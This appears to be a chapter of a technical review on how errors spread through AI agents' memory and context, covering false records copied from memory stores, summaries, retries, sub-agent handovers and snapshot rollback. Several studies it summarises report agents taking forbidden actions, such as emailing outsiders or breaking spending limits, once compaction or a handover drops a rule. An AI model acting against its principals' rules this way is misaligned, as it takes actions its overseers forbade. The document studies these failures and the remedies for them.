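When almost all stored records are correct, whether errors spread depends on how often the model copies a lone false record that it retrieves. If 1% of records are false and the agent retrieves eight at a time, about 8% of retrievals contain a false record, nearly always just one. If the model copies that record 20% of the time, about 1.6% of new records are false and the proportion of false records grows, whereas at 10% only about 0.8% are false and the proportion shrinks. The proportion grows when the probability of copying is above 1/k, where k is the number of records retrieved, so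 the threshold here is 1/8.

Chen and colleagues also tested this threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities. In 353 of 360 runs, comparing a model's measured copying probability with 1/8 correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall.

### Two outcomes and a misleading average

In the main experiment, five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters started with stores of ten records, nine of them false. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with more than half of the records false, 39 ended with less than 31% false, and the other 8 ended in between. The final share of false records averaged 79%, but only 18 runs ended within 10 percentage points of that average.

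The one true record always stays in the store, so the share of false records can't exceed (n−1)/n, where n is the total number of records stored. After 150 additions to the original ten records, n is 160 and the maximum is 159/160, or 0.9938. The paper's introduction describes n as the number of records retrieved per step, but that number was eight, so only the size of the store gives this maximum.

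In two runs of Gemma 3 27B, the first retrieval contained seven false records and one true one. The model then wrote the true figure in one run and the false figure in the other. After 150 steps, the store was 6.9% false in the run where it wrote the true figure and 99.4% false in the other. These were the model's lowest and highest results.

The gap between the outcomes depends on models copying false records more often when they retrieve more of them. Chen and colleagues ran the same process with a simulated writer that ignored the store and wrote false records 30% of the time. The false share ended between 35% and 50% in 113 of these 300 runs, but in only 7 of the 220 model runs. They also simulated each model using its measured copy function. On average, the simulated share of runs that ended mostly false was within about 8 percentage points of the real share, even for topics they hadn't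 used to measure the function.

The drift equation alone doesn't explain the two outcomes. For four of the five models, the average drift at the start was downward, yet most of their runs ended mostly false. Chen and colleagues had expected chance variation to account for this and to matter less in larger stores. Starting with eight times as many records should have cut the spread of outcomes by a factor of 2.8, but the spread fell by a factor of only 1.07. It is also unclear why runs diverge so early. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction of change after two steps matched the final outcome, although the store was still small enough that either outcome was possible.

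Even when only one of the ten starting records was false, Gemma 3 27B ended with a mostly false store in 10 of 20 runs. The final false share averaged 46%, but no run ended between 31% and 51%. Larger models did no better when most of the starting records were false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o did in 14 of 20. Both models are now well behind the frontier, so newer ones may copy less from the store.

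Since the true record stays in the store, repeated retrieval can still find it. In stores that were 90% false, four of the models answered correctly in 13–23% of single attempts, but gave the right answer at least once in eight attempts for 63–75% of items. An agent could treat disagreement between repeated retrievals as a warning. This warning becomes rare when only one record in 160 is true, because a random draw of eight records then has only a 5% chance of including it.

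### Checks, filters and marks of origin

Chen and colleagues gave each run 15 checks and varied only their timing. In each check, the harness recorded the verified figure instead of the model's answer.

| Timing of the 15 checks | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| First 15 steps | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| Last 15 steps | 40% |
| No checks | 47% |

Each row covers only 15 runs, so neighbouring rows differ by one or two runs. But early checks also did best and late checks worst in a larger experiment, with 220 runs per schedule and 45 to 120 checks per run.

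Early checks reduce the share of false records more than late ones do, because the store is still small. If a store holds ten records and nine are false, adding fifteen true records lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. If the store has already grown to 145 records and is still 90% false, the same fifteen records lower it only to 82%. Early checks also change what the model reads, and therefore writes, for the rest of the run.

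A consistency filter accepts the model's answer only if it agrees with the majority of the retrieved records. When most of the stored records were true at the start, the filter helped or made no difference for each of the five models. When most were false, it rejected corrections and admitted more copies of the error. In a further test with three models, the average final share of false records was between 73% and 93% without the filter and 99.4% with it. This was the simplest possible filter, and deployed filters usually check more than agreement and may not fail in the same way.

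Labels showing where each record came from had no consistent effect. They lowered the copying rate from 0.80 to 0.22 in one model and raised it from 0.31 to 0.58 in another. The agent's own records were about as reliable as those it had read, so knowing that the agent had written a record gave little reason to distrust it. Labels helped when they were accurate. When the researchers scrambled them, the results for all five models were closer to those with deliberately misleading labels than to those with accurate ones.

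The last intervention replaced one of the eight retrieved records with the agent's own previous answer. In stores where most records were false at the start, four models did about as well as before and one did worse. Results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

### Random draws and ranked searches

Real stores usually rank notes by how closely they match the query, often using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. When Chen and colleagues switched from random retrieval to this kind of ranking, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% for stores that started mostly true, and rose from 93% to 100% for stores that started mostly false. Each figure comes from at most 30 runs, but the drop of 50 percentage points is large enough to take seriously.

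The ranking compared records with the question, which didn't contain the figure, so it couldn't favour correct records. It returned the same eight records at every step, whereas random draws kept changing. A fixed selection tends to preserve whatever the store began with. For stores with ranked search, the experiments with random draws therefore probably overstate the danger when most records are correct and understate it when most are false.

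Tests with invented companies also overstate how readily models copy errors. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the error every time for invented companies. For real capitals, they copied it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

Chen and colleagues graded 87 claims and list 37 as failed, withdrawn, undecidable or otherwise limited. One failed prediction was that fewer than half of the runs with large models would end mostly false. The two separate outcomes and the advantage of early checks held up in the larger samples, so they are the most reliable findings.

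### Stores that replace their notes

Replacing old notes changes the long-run behaviour. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that gives each task four slots. Two hold evidence from successful attempts and two from failures, and each pair has one long-term and one more recent entry. New experience updates or replaces an entry, so the store doesn't grow with every attempt.

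Let g be the highest probability that a sound slot becomes wrong at a given update, and c the lowest probability that an update corrects a wrong one. As with the alternating string whose model could recover, these two probabilities determine the long-run result. The share of wrong slots is at most:

g / (g + c)

If g is 0.05 and c is 0.2, at most 20% of the four slots, or 0.8 slots, are wrong on average. Yang and colleagues write g as γ, which is unrelated to the copy function.

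This bound doesn't apply to an append-only store, where a wrong record is never corrected and can only shrink as a share of the total. The ceiling of (n−1)/n doesn't apply if the agent can overwrite records, because it may overwrite the last true one. Replacement is safe only if corrections are frequent enough. If wrong notes lead the agent to write more wrong notes, g may be high, and most slots could then be wrong without exceeding the bound.

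Notes can also be kept or dropped based on how often the agent succeeds after retrieving them. Yang and colleagues show that this can reward a bad note. Suppose a note lowers the chance of success from 80% to 78%, but the search tends to return it with an excellent note, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time when it has both. The bad note then gets a score of 90%. Retrieving it more often makes this score more precise but doesn't show that the high success rate comes from the other note. Yang and colleagues call this the memory-reward trap.

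Their four-slot store leaves fewer notes exposed to this error, but it doesn't fix the scoring itself. It had the highest average score across three sets of agent tasks, 2.9 percentage points above the strongest baseline tested on all three.

### Summaries that drop a rule

After a harness compacts the context, the agent no longer sees anything the summary left out, including rules it had been following. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what happens to such rules. An agent might learn at the start of a session that it must never email people outside the company. After many unrelated steps and one compaction, a user asks it to email an outside lawyer.

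None of the seven models broke a rule when the full history was in context. After the history was compacted, they broke one in 30% of episodes, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, since most of these actions were ordinary and helpful.

The violations came from the rule's absence, not from the length of the context. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in a long, uncompacted context. A summary that omitted the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and restoring the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to zero. Chen also had three models continue from each other's summaries. Each cell in the table gives the share of 15 runs in which the agent broke a rule.

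| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the failure depends on the summariser rather than the agent. GLM's good record does seem to come from its summaries, because it often broke rules when it worked from another model's. But among agents working from DeepSeek's summaries, the rate of rule-breaking ranged from 33% to 93%, so the agent matters too.

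Compaction mostly affected rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit or a required language. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without a reminder. Shorter summaries lost more rules, and violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Chen deliberately used short summaries, so the main figure of 30% may be too high for a harness that allows longer ones.

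Exempting rules from compaction and reinserting them word for word afterwards took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. In a separate test, agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions. Someone has to identify the rules first, which is harder when the agent inferred a constraint during its work, such as that other modules interpret a setting's value as seconds.

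### Summaries that keep the slant

A summary can also preserve the effect of a bad message while removing the words that would reveal it. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussions between agents that kept a running summary. They ran each discussion twice, telling the first agent to reply hostilely in one run and constructively in the other. The later agents had the same neutral instructions in both runs.

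A toxicity classifier scored summaries from the hostile version below 0.5, the usual threshold for flagging a text. A typical summary might say that the discussion had become heated and that participants strongly disagreed. Later agents still wrote more toxic replies than in the paired neutral discussions, even when Wang and colleagues included only discussions whose summaries scored below the threshold. The later agents also saw the message they were replying to, so the summary may not account for the whole difference.

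Cleaning the text before summarising it greatly reduced this hidden effect. Cleaning the finished summary could leave the effect in place, because a toxic-word filter detects little once the summariser has paraphrased those words.

The hostility in this experiment came from another agent's instructions, but summaries can hide an agent's own errors in a similar way. In the invented example of the helper that returns milliseconds, a summary might include the sentence "The project measures time in milliseconds." This looks like a finding about the project and omits the fact that the agent wrote the helper itself. An agent that reads the full transcript could still notice that it wrote the helper.

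### Searches that follow an early guess

An agent's conclusions also affect what it searches for. Suppose it has to identify a chemist who won a certain prize, taught in two cities and later wrote a novel. It finds a prize-winner who taught in one of the cities and puts that person's name in every later query. The results may support or contradict the guess, but if the guess is wrong, they are unlikely to mention the right chemist. The pages it collects can become one-sided even if each one is accurate.

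Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, use the term task-state contamination for the general problem of unsupported guesses and outdated plans staying in the history and distorting later decisions. They had a model label each action in successful runs after seeing the whole run. It labelled 60% of search actions as noisy, compared with 28% in software engineering and 25% in terminal tasks. Noisy actions include repeated and irrelevant steps as well as those that follow a wrong lead, so the share caused by early guesses must be smaller. In the cases Sun and colleagues inspected, unverified guesses had narrowed the search, or the agent had accepted related evidence without making the check the question required.

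They then trained a second model to judge each proposed step before the agent took it. When this model judged a step noisy, it replaced both the agent's reasoning and its action. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent, the average number of different web pages opened per question rose from 7.7 to 10.1, and the longest series of searches without opening a page fell from 16.9 to 13.2.

The table compares ways of intervening on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

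| Intervention | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9% |
| The agent tries the noisy step again | 36.2% |
| The second model gives the agent a hint | 41.8% |
| The second model replaces only the reasoning | 41.8% |
| The second model replaces only the action | 45.8% |
| The second model replaces both | 48.1% |
| The second model replaces both, at randomly chosen steps | 44.1% |

Asking the agent to try again did worse than leaving it alone. A new attempt from the same history might return to the same guess, but that can't fully explain the result, because retries helped on terminal tasks. Replacing randomly chosen steps achieved almost half of the full gain, so part of the improvement must come from using another trained model, whether or not the replaced steps are the ones where the search has narrowed.

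### Notes linked to their evidence

A short note leaves out most of what happened, and small details can reverse its effect. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, a 2026 paper on verified memory, gives an example from a household game in which the agent had to look at an alarm clock under a desk lamp. Without a note, the agent chose to go somewhere with a probability of 84%. A note that presented going to the desk as the next action raised that probability. When a similar note presented it as already done, the agent preferred to look around from where it stood.

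In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without notes. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and traced 52% of the failures to a note the agent had followed. In 70 cases the note was wrong, in 41 it didn't apply to the task, in 45 the agent misused it, and in 28 the agent overlooked a better one. The other failures had no visible link to any note, and many could have happened without memory.

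Notes can easily be wrong because the system that writes them receives only a success or failure signal for each run and has to guess which of the many actions mattered. According to one note, a task was complete once an object stood beside a lit lamp. The run that the note was based on contradicted this, but the agent had no access to that run.

In WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' system, each note links to an explanation of why the run it came from succeeded or failed, and to the unchanged record of that run. The agent is prompted to follow these links when an action fails, or when a note lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another note.

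| | Average score | Failures on tasks usually solved without notes |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Notes without links | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Notes with links | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The 9.7% in the first row comes from running the agent again without notes, so chance alone causes quite a few of these failures. Adding the links improved both measures and raised the cost per task by 17%. When a failed action, an obstacle or a doubt about a note led the agent to open an old run, it scored 10.4 points higher than with the unlinked notes, compared with 3.7 points higher when nothing had gone wrong.

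Some of the improvement may not come from the evidence. Agents with linked notes also did better in runs where they never opened a link, and they reported using fewer notes in those runs. The instructions to question the notes may have made them more selective. Agents without links didn't receive these instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the evidence.

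In principle, links would also help with the copies that accumulate in an append-only store, because the agent could see that eight notes from the same run are only one piece of evidence. In the milliseconds example, a link from the note about the project's unit of time would lead to step 12, where the agent chose milliseconds without looking at the configuration. Lee and colleagues didn't test such a loop, because their notes stayed fixed while the agent worked on new tasks. The agent also has to choose to open the old run, and in three text-based games it did so in only 22% of attempts at easy tasks and 44% at hard ones.

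## Restarting, trimming and isolating the context

An agent may never open the record that would show that a note is wrong. The harness can still intervene, because it controls what the model reads. It can delete a failed attempt, cut off old turns, or give part of the task to a second agent with an empty context. These remedies don't undo edits to files, so they can only stop errors that reach the model again through the transcript.

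### Retrying with the failure in view

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent that retries a task while its failed attempt is still in the context. An attempt has T steps, and all of them have to succeed. The chance of an error at each step is ε0 in the first attempt and a higher value, ε1, in every later one. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p0 = (1−ε0)^T, and each later one with probability p1 = (1−ε1)^T. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

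p0 + (1 − p0)[1 − (1 − p1)^(K−1)]

The first term is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The second is the chance that it fails but at least one of the K−1 contaminated attempts succeeds. If every attempt had a clean context and was independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p0)^K.

Yang's main example has p0 = 0.761, p1 = 0.113 and K = 3. The first attempt fails 23.9% of the time, and the two retries succeed in 1 − 0.887², or 21.3%, of those cases, which raises the overall success rate by 5.1 points to 81.2%. With three independent clean attempts, the success rate would be 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. If the model is right, clearing the context before each retry would raise the success rate by more than 17 percentage points.

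### Hard tasks can produce the same numbers

Both figures in this example come from Verdent, which makes a coding agent. Its 2025 *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives a success rate of 76.1% for one attempt and 81.2% for up to three, on 500 software issues. Yang used the first figure as p0 and solved for the p1 that reproduces the second. Yang's paper reports a fitting error below 0.001, but a free parameter can match almost any single number, so the close fit is no evidence for the model. Verdent describes the attempts as consecutive but doesn't say whether the agent could see its earlier attempts during later ones.

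Differences in difficulty between issues could explain the figures without any contamination. Suppose an agent can solve 81.2% of the issues, with a 93.7% chance per attempt, and can never solve the rest. One attempt succeeds 76.1% of the time, and three attempts solve 81.2% of the issues. Clearing the context would not contribute to this improvement, because every context was already clean.

Yang's own data show that this is a serious possibility. An agent called USEagent, which made independent attempts, solved 33.2% of its tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five. If all the tasks had been equally hard, five independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. For another agent, OpenHands, the corresponding figures were 26.8%, 44.1% and 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to differences in difficulty between tasks, and the same explanation could hold for the Verdent figures.

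The paper's theorem that clean restarts always do better adds no evidence either, because it follows directly from the assumptions that p1 is below p0 and that clearing the context restores p0.

Some of the other mathematics is wrong. The paper defines a = ln(1/(1−p0)) and b = ln(1/(1−p1)) and states that b is larger, but it is smaller whenever p1 is below p0. A theorem about the best number of steps per attempt wrongly approximates the chance of failure by multiplying chances of success. In the paper's model, fewer steps are always better, because each attempt is more likely to succeed and a fixed budget allows more attempts. Neither error affects the formula for K attempts.

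### Deleting, describing or forbidding a failed call

Gumaan tested a small-scale version of the clean restart, in which the harness deletes each failed call and its error message before the model continues. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, attempted 24 simulated office tasks of up to six steps each, always choosing the most likely next token.

| What the harness did with failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
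|---|---|---|---|
| Kept them | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept them and told the model not to repeat them | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced them with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted them | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept them and blocked the model from writing them again | 42% | 8% | 12% |

Deleting the failed call led to by far the most repetition, because it restores the exact context that produced the call. A deterministic model given the same context writes the same call again.

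Replacing the call with a description avoids this because it changes the context and removes the text the model might copy. In Gumaan's probability tests, a description removed 76% of the effect. A bare statement that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came mainly from removing the call's text.

The instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on how likely those calls were in those tests, and the drop in the table from 31% to 24% could be chance. Agents with this instruction did solve four more tasks than agents without it. Gumaan doesn't offer a firm explanation, and the size of the gain is very uncertain with only 24 tasks.

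Less repetition didn't lead to more solved tasks. In 18% of its actions, this model wrote ordinary prose instead of a tool call, and changing the transcript is unlikely to fix that. Blocking a call also doesn't make the model reconsider it. In one run, the agent kept its faulty command and added pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument.

### When a clean retry differs from the first attempt

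Yang recommends clearing the context, but Gumaan found that doing so after each failed call caused the most repetition. They disagree largely because Yang assumes that clean attempts are independent. If the model is deterministic and its inputs don't change, every clean attempt repeats the first. In Yang's example, three such attempts would solve 76.1% of tasks, fewer than the 81.2% that contaminated attempts would solve.

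A clean retry can turn out differently because the model samples, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities, but sampling doesn't make the original mistake less likely. If a model makes a particular mistake 90% of the time, three clean attempts will all include it 73% of the time.

Whether restarting helps also depends on what caused the failure. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents with temporary faults such as timeouts. They used 30 tasks that Qwen3 30B normally solved, so task difficulty couldn't explain much of the result. Agents that restarted after an early fault finished correctly in 112 of 120 runs, compared with 91 of 120 for agents that continued with an error notice. The model was deterministic, so restarting meant making the same calls again, which was the right thing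 to do because the fault happened only once and the agent hadn't caused it. With sampling, restarting succeeded in 58 of 60 runs and continuing in 47 of 60.

These restarts also reset the tools to their initial state, so a clean context may account for only part of the advantage. They had a cost as well. Let S be the energy an agent has used before the fault, E the energy of a complete new attempt, and Δ any extra energy that continuing needs beyond the unfinished part of the task. If restarting succeeds with probability pR and continuing with probability pK, restarting uses less energy per correct result when:

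(S + E) / pR < (E + Δ) / pK

When the fault came early, S was small and restarting used 22% less energy per correct result than continuing. Continuing used 24% less than restarting when the fault came late, because a restart had to repeat most of the task.

### Keeping the diagnosis

A clean restart also discards what the agent learned from the failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how much this matters on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a failed call, the harness added a note with the name of the call, the quoted error and the kind of action to take next. In some conversations, it also deleted the original call and error message.

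Deleting the failed exchange made little difference when the same note was in a new user turn. Models chose the right action slightly more often with the exchange left in, by 3.8 percentage points for the smaller models and 1.9 for the larger ones. Deletion seems fairly safe if the harness preserves the diagnosis elsewhere, but it didn't help here.

The results were less reassuring at 30 places in real coding sessions where the researchers inserted errors. Qwen3.6-27B chose correctly in 57.8% of cases with the exchange kept and 45.6% with it deleted. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figures were 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the note while keeping the exchange raised accuracy by 34 percentage points over the unedited conversation for both models, so the advice in the note mattered much more than the deletion.

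Deletion may also keep an agent from stopping when it should. When an error couldn't be fixed and the agent should have told the user, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of unedited conversations. It stopped in only 2% when the harness deleted the exchange and attached the note to the user's earlier message. It stopped every time when the harness kept the exchange and put the note in a new turn. The note's position also changed, so deletion may not be the only cause of the drop.

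Woo and colleagues' models also didn't have the main problem that Gumaan's had. After a temporary error, when repeating the call was correct, five of the six models in Woo and colleagues' first experiment repeated it in at most 37% of unedited conversations. A harness that discourages all repetition would make such models retry even less often.

### Restarting an attempt that hasn't failed yet

Some harnesses use a monitor to predict that an attempt will fail and restart it early. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that an accurate monitor can still lower the success rate. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed if left alone, and the monitor is right about 90% of both the successes and the failures. It then stops half of all attempts, including 5% that would have succeeded. If a new attempt succeeds with probability R in the remaining budget, the change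 in the overall success rate is:

0.5R − 0.05

The monitor lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if R is 0 and raises it by 35 if R is 0.8. It breaks even when R is 0.1. Whether it helps depends on the new attempt's chance of success within the remaining budget, which can't be inferred from the monitor's accuracy.

Jain and Vedam examined restarting with a coding agent on 19 issues from SymPy, a mathematics library. Restarting after 16 of 30 calls appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.3 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt. Restarting lowered another model's success rate by 42.3 points, because attempts still unfinished after 16 calls often went on to succeed.

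They also tested a context reset that kept the workspace. After an attempt ended in an error, the harness discarded the conversation, left the agent's edits in place and supplied an automatic description of the current state. The reset changed how attempts failed, but only one attempt succeeded out of 20 with the reset and 20 without. Because success was so rare, the experiment could have detected only a very large benefit. It does show that a stale conversation wasn't the only obstacle in these runs.

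### Keeping only the latest turns

A harness can also trim the context continuously. In their running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, and it stayed accurate for longer as they made this window smaller. A smaller window contains fewer old mistakes but also less text, so this test alone doesn't separate the two effects.

The running sum is ideal for trimming because the next total depends only on the previous total and the new number, but a coding agent may need a requirement from the first turn or an error message from step 12. Scores on coding tasks fell when Li and colleagues replaced models' earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The agent can write a summary before the harness deletes old turns, but Shao and colleagues point out that its later inputs then depend on its own output again.

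Asking the model to check its old answers worked poorly compared with removing them. Sinha and colleagues told models to recompute the whole sum before each new step. Gemma 3 models improved at first, then filled their context with checks and did worse. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

### Sub-agents with their own context

Isolation aims to keep mistakes and clutter out of the main context from the start. The main agent gives part of the task to a sub-agent, which works in a separate context and returns a report. *RobotUse* (2026), which uses this design to control robots, writes the update in a form that in plain type reads:

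H(i+1) = H(i) + (g(i), ρ(h(i)))

H(i) is the main agent's history before it delegates subtask i, g(i) is the subtask, and h(i) is the sub-agent's history. The function ρ turns h(i) into a report, and the plus sign again means appending. Even if a sub-agent runs 40 commands and 15 of them fail, the main agent's history gains only one instruction and one report.

Switching to a sub-agent takes some computation. The sub-agent has different instructions and tools, so the server can't reuse its earlier work on the main context. *SmoothAgent* (2026) reduces the resulting delay by preparing the new context while the main agent is still writing its instruction to the sub-agent.

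An agent sometimes does better with some earlier context than with none. *AOrchestra* (2026) tested sub-agents on 50 questions from the GAIA benchmark, giving them either only their instruction, the main agent's whole context, or a selection made by the main agent. The selection gave the highest score. Sub-agents with only an instruction lacked important results from earlier steps, while those with the whole context also received irrelevant material. But a selection can reintroduce the main agent's mistaken beliefs, since the main agent will tend to pass on what it considers relevant.

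Fresh contexts seem particularly suitable for checking work. In the essay experiment by Jane Pan and colleagues, the scores of a judge that hadn't seen the earlier exchange stayed much closer to human scores than those of a judge that had. But gains in coding can be small. Verdent found that a code-review sub-agent raised the success rate within three attempts by about 0.5 percentage points, or two or three of the 500 issues.

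### What a report leaves out

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) points out that if a sub-agent computes a result but doesn't report it to the main agent, the result is lost. If the harness shortens a result by keeping only its beginning, facts near the end can also be lost.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much knowledge survives a series of handovers. The experiment used 56 small text games with hidden rules. The layout changed after every attempt, so the player had to work out the rules instead of memorizing moves. One agent played eight times with its whole history in context. In a parallel chain, eight agents played once each, and each received only a 300-character note from the agent before it.

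All six models learned less in the chain. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history was lost, and the chain performed about as well after eight attempts as the single agent had after four. The length limit alone can't explain this, because the designers had stated each game's rules in at most 300 characters, and even the weakest model won almost every time with those notes.

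In one further chain, each new agent received the complete record of earlier attempts and did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not cause the loss. In another, agents still played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the complete record. For the stronger models, this recovered 70–82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Most of the loss therefore came from writing each note from only the previous note and one new attempt, because a rule that takes several attempts to understand disappears if no writer sees all of them.

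Instructions to record evidence or to keep a structured list of confirmed and rejected ideas made little difference. The result suggests keeping sub-agents' full records and writing any later summary from them. A single report by a sub-agent that has seen all of its own work should lose less information than a chain of reports, although these games don't show how much a longer report on a coding task would lose.

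Restrictions can weaken at a handover, much as rules can drop out of a compacted context. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested handovers that changed how a fixed restriction reached the next agent. In one condition, where the handover passed on responsibility for an unresolved approval, the restriction survived in 65.8% of 120 cases, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 30.8%.

A separate context also doesn't protect against a misleading workspace. In the invented example of the helper that returns milliseconds, suppose the main agent delegates the retry code to a sub-agent at step 40. The sub-agent searches the project, finds `elapsed` and copies its unit, as the main agent did. It is even less likely to notice the mistake, because it can't see the transcript showing that the main agent wrote `elapsed` at step 12.

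## Snapshots, rollback and isolated workspaces

To remove `elapsed` without relying on the agent to notice its mistake, the harness would have to restore a snapshot from before step 12, which would also remove everything the agent built on the helper. The rollback works cleanly only if the snapshot covers everything the agent changed and the agent's context matches the restored workspace.

### What a snapshot has to hold

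*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides what an agent can change into local state (files and running processes) and remote state (such as records in a hosted database). The agent's context has to match both. Restoring only some of the three can produce a combination that never existed during the run.

| Restored | Not restored | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Processes | A server keeps running code that is no longer in the project |
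| Files | Remote database | A report on disk disagrees with the records it describes |
| Files and database | Context | The agent relies on an edit that no longer exists |
| Context | Files | The agent finds its own edits with no record of making them |

If the harness restores the files from step 11 but keeps the transcript from step 60, the agent still reads that it wrote the function `elapsed` and that the test passed, so it may call `elapsed` even though the function no longer exists. Pakhomov and colleagues found that models often failed to make a missing change when the transcript falsely reported success, as this one does.

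Cutting the transcript back to step 11 as well would make it match the workspace, but the agent could then write the same helper again, as it could after a clean restart.

In *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history*, a bug report from August 2025, a user of the coding agent Cursor described trying to undo a rollback. The conversation came back but the files did not, and the agent tried to carry on without them.

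### How Planarian saves and restores state

Planarian is a program that runs between the harness and the agent's tools. Its snapshots, called statepoints, also hold a description of the saved state and a record of how later attempts from that point turned out. The local part of the agent's work runs in a container, which gives a group of processes its own file system and separates them from the rest of the machine. Planarian takes a snapshot in five steps:

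1. It waits for current tool calls to finish and blocks new ones.
2. It freezes the processes in the container.
3. It saves the processes' memory and the file system, copying only what has changed since the last snapshot where it can.
4. It notes its position in a log of calls to remote services.
5. It unfreezes the processes, and it treats the statepoint as valid only if every part succeeded.

Many remote services offer no snapshots, so Planarian records how to undo each call. When the agent changes a database, Planarian copies the affected rows, makes the change, and records which rows it touched, all in one transaction. A rollback undoes changes in reverse order because later changes may depend on earlier ones. If the agent marks an order as shipped and then adds an invoice, the rollback deletes the invoice and then restores the order's old status.

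To roll back, Planarian stops the container, undoes any remote calls made since the snapshot, and restores the files and then the processes. It leaves the agent's context unchanged and gives the harness a notice to append that describes the restored state and the earlier attempts. The agent then knows that its edits are gone and still remembers why they failed.

Planarian can also fork a statepoint, starting a second container from it while the first continues. The two containers have separate files and processes. They can also use separate branches of a remote database if the service supports them. If it doesn't, Planarian blocks the fork from using the proxy for that service, so one attempt can't interfere with the other.

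The design assumes that nobody else changes the remote data the agent works with. In a shared database, restoring an old row could overwrite a colleague's newer change.

### Overhead and effect on tasks

A model might act differently on each run, so Guo and colleagues recorded agents' tool calls and replayed the same calls with and without snapshots. The table gives the extra time per task compared with no snapshots. The last column is for a simpler method that makes a full copy every time.

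| Tasks | Planarian | Full copies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks | 3% | – |

The overhead is low partly because Planarian saves state while the model is still writing its next response. A faster model would leave less time for this. CRIU, the tool Planarian uses to save processes, normally has to copy all memory again after a restore, but Planarian avoids this. With 8 GB of memory in use, its first snapshot after a rollback was 11 times as fast.

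The evidence that rollback improves an agent's results comes from three games. Within 100 steps, an agent that could return to earlier saved states scored 15 times as much in Mario as an agent without snapshots, and 1.4 times as much in both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Mario is an especially favourable case because rollback lets an agent retry the part where it died instead of restarting the game.

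Some of the gain also came from saving snapshots, not from rolling back to them. Agents that saved after each step but couldn't roll back scored higher than agents without snapshots, perhaps because saving changed the timing of the game. For coding, administration and database tasks, Guo and colleagues measured only speed, so the results don't show whether Planarian helps agents complete those tasks.

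### What current coding agents save

A commit in Git, the standard version-control system, saves selected project files but no running processes or database contents. Git also supports worktrees, which are additional working copies of a project. OpenAI's *Worktrees* explains that Codex uses them to run several tasks on one project at once. Each worktree has its own project files. According to the Git manual, it shares everything else with the original repository except a few files, such as the record of which version is checked out.

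A worktree keeps one agent's half-finished edits out of another agent's searches, but it doesn't separate agents that use the same local database or network port. A container can separate them, and OpenAI runs Codex's cloud tasks in containers. Neither kind of isolation helps if both agents write to the same remote service.

Several coding agents also have their own checkpoints. The table is based on the makers' documentation for Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI (*Checkpointing*), Amazon's agent Kiro (*Checkpoints*), and the app-building platform Replit (*Checkpoints and Rollbacks*).

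| Agent | When it saves | What it can restore | Notable gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Files, conversation or both | Changes from shell commands; most sub-agents' edits |
| Gemini CLI | Before a tool changes files | Files and conversation together | Off by default |
| Kiro | At each user prompt | Files and conversation together | Files the agent didn't change |
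| Replit | At milestones, such as a finished feature | Files, conversation and development database | Database only on request; production database excluded |

Cursor's 2025 documentation describes a similar feature that tracks only the agent's changes. The makers of Cursor and Claude Code both advise users to keep using Git for permanent history.

These gaps can matter in ordinary work. Suppose the agent created the `elapsed` helper with Claude Code's editing tool but changed the configuration to `timeout = 30000` with a shell command. Rewinding the code would remove the helper but leave the new timeout, which is wrong for every other module.

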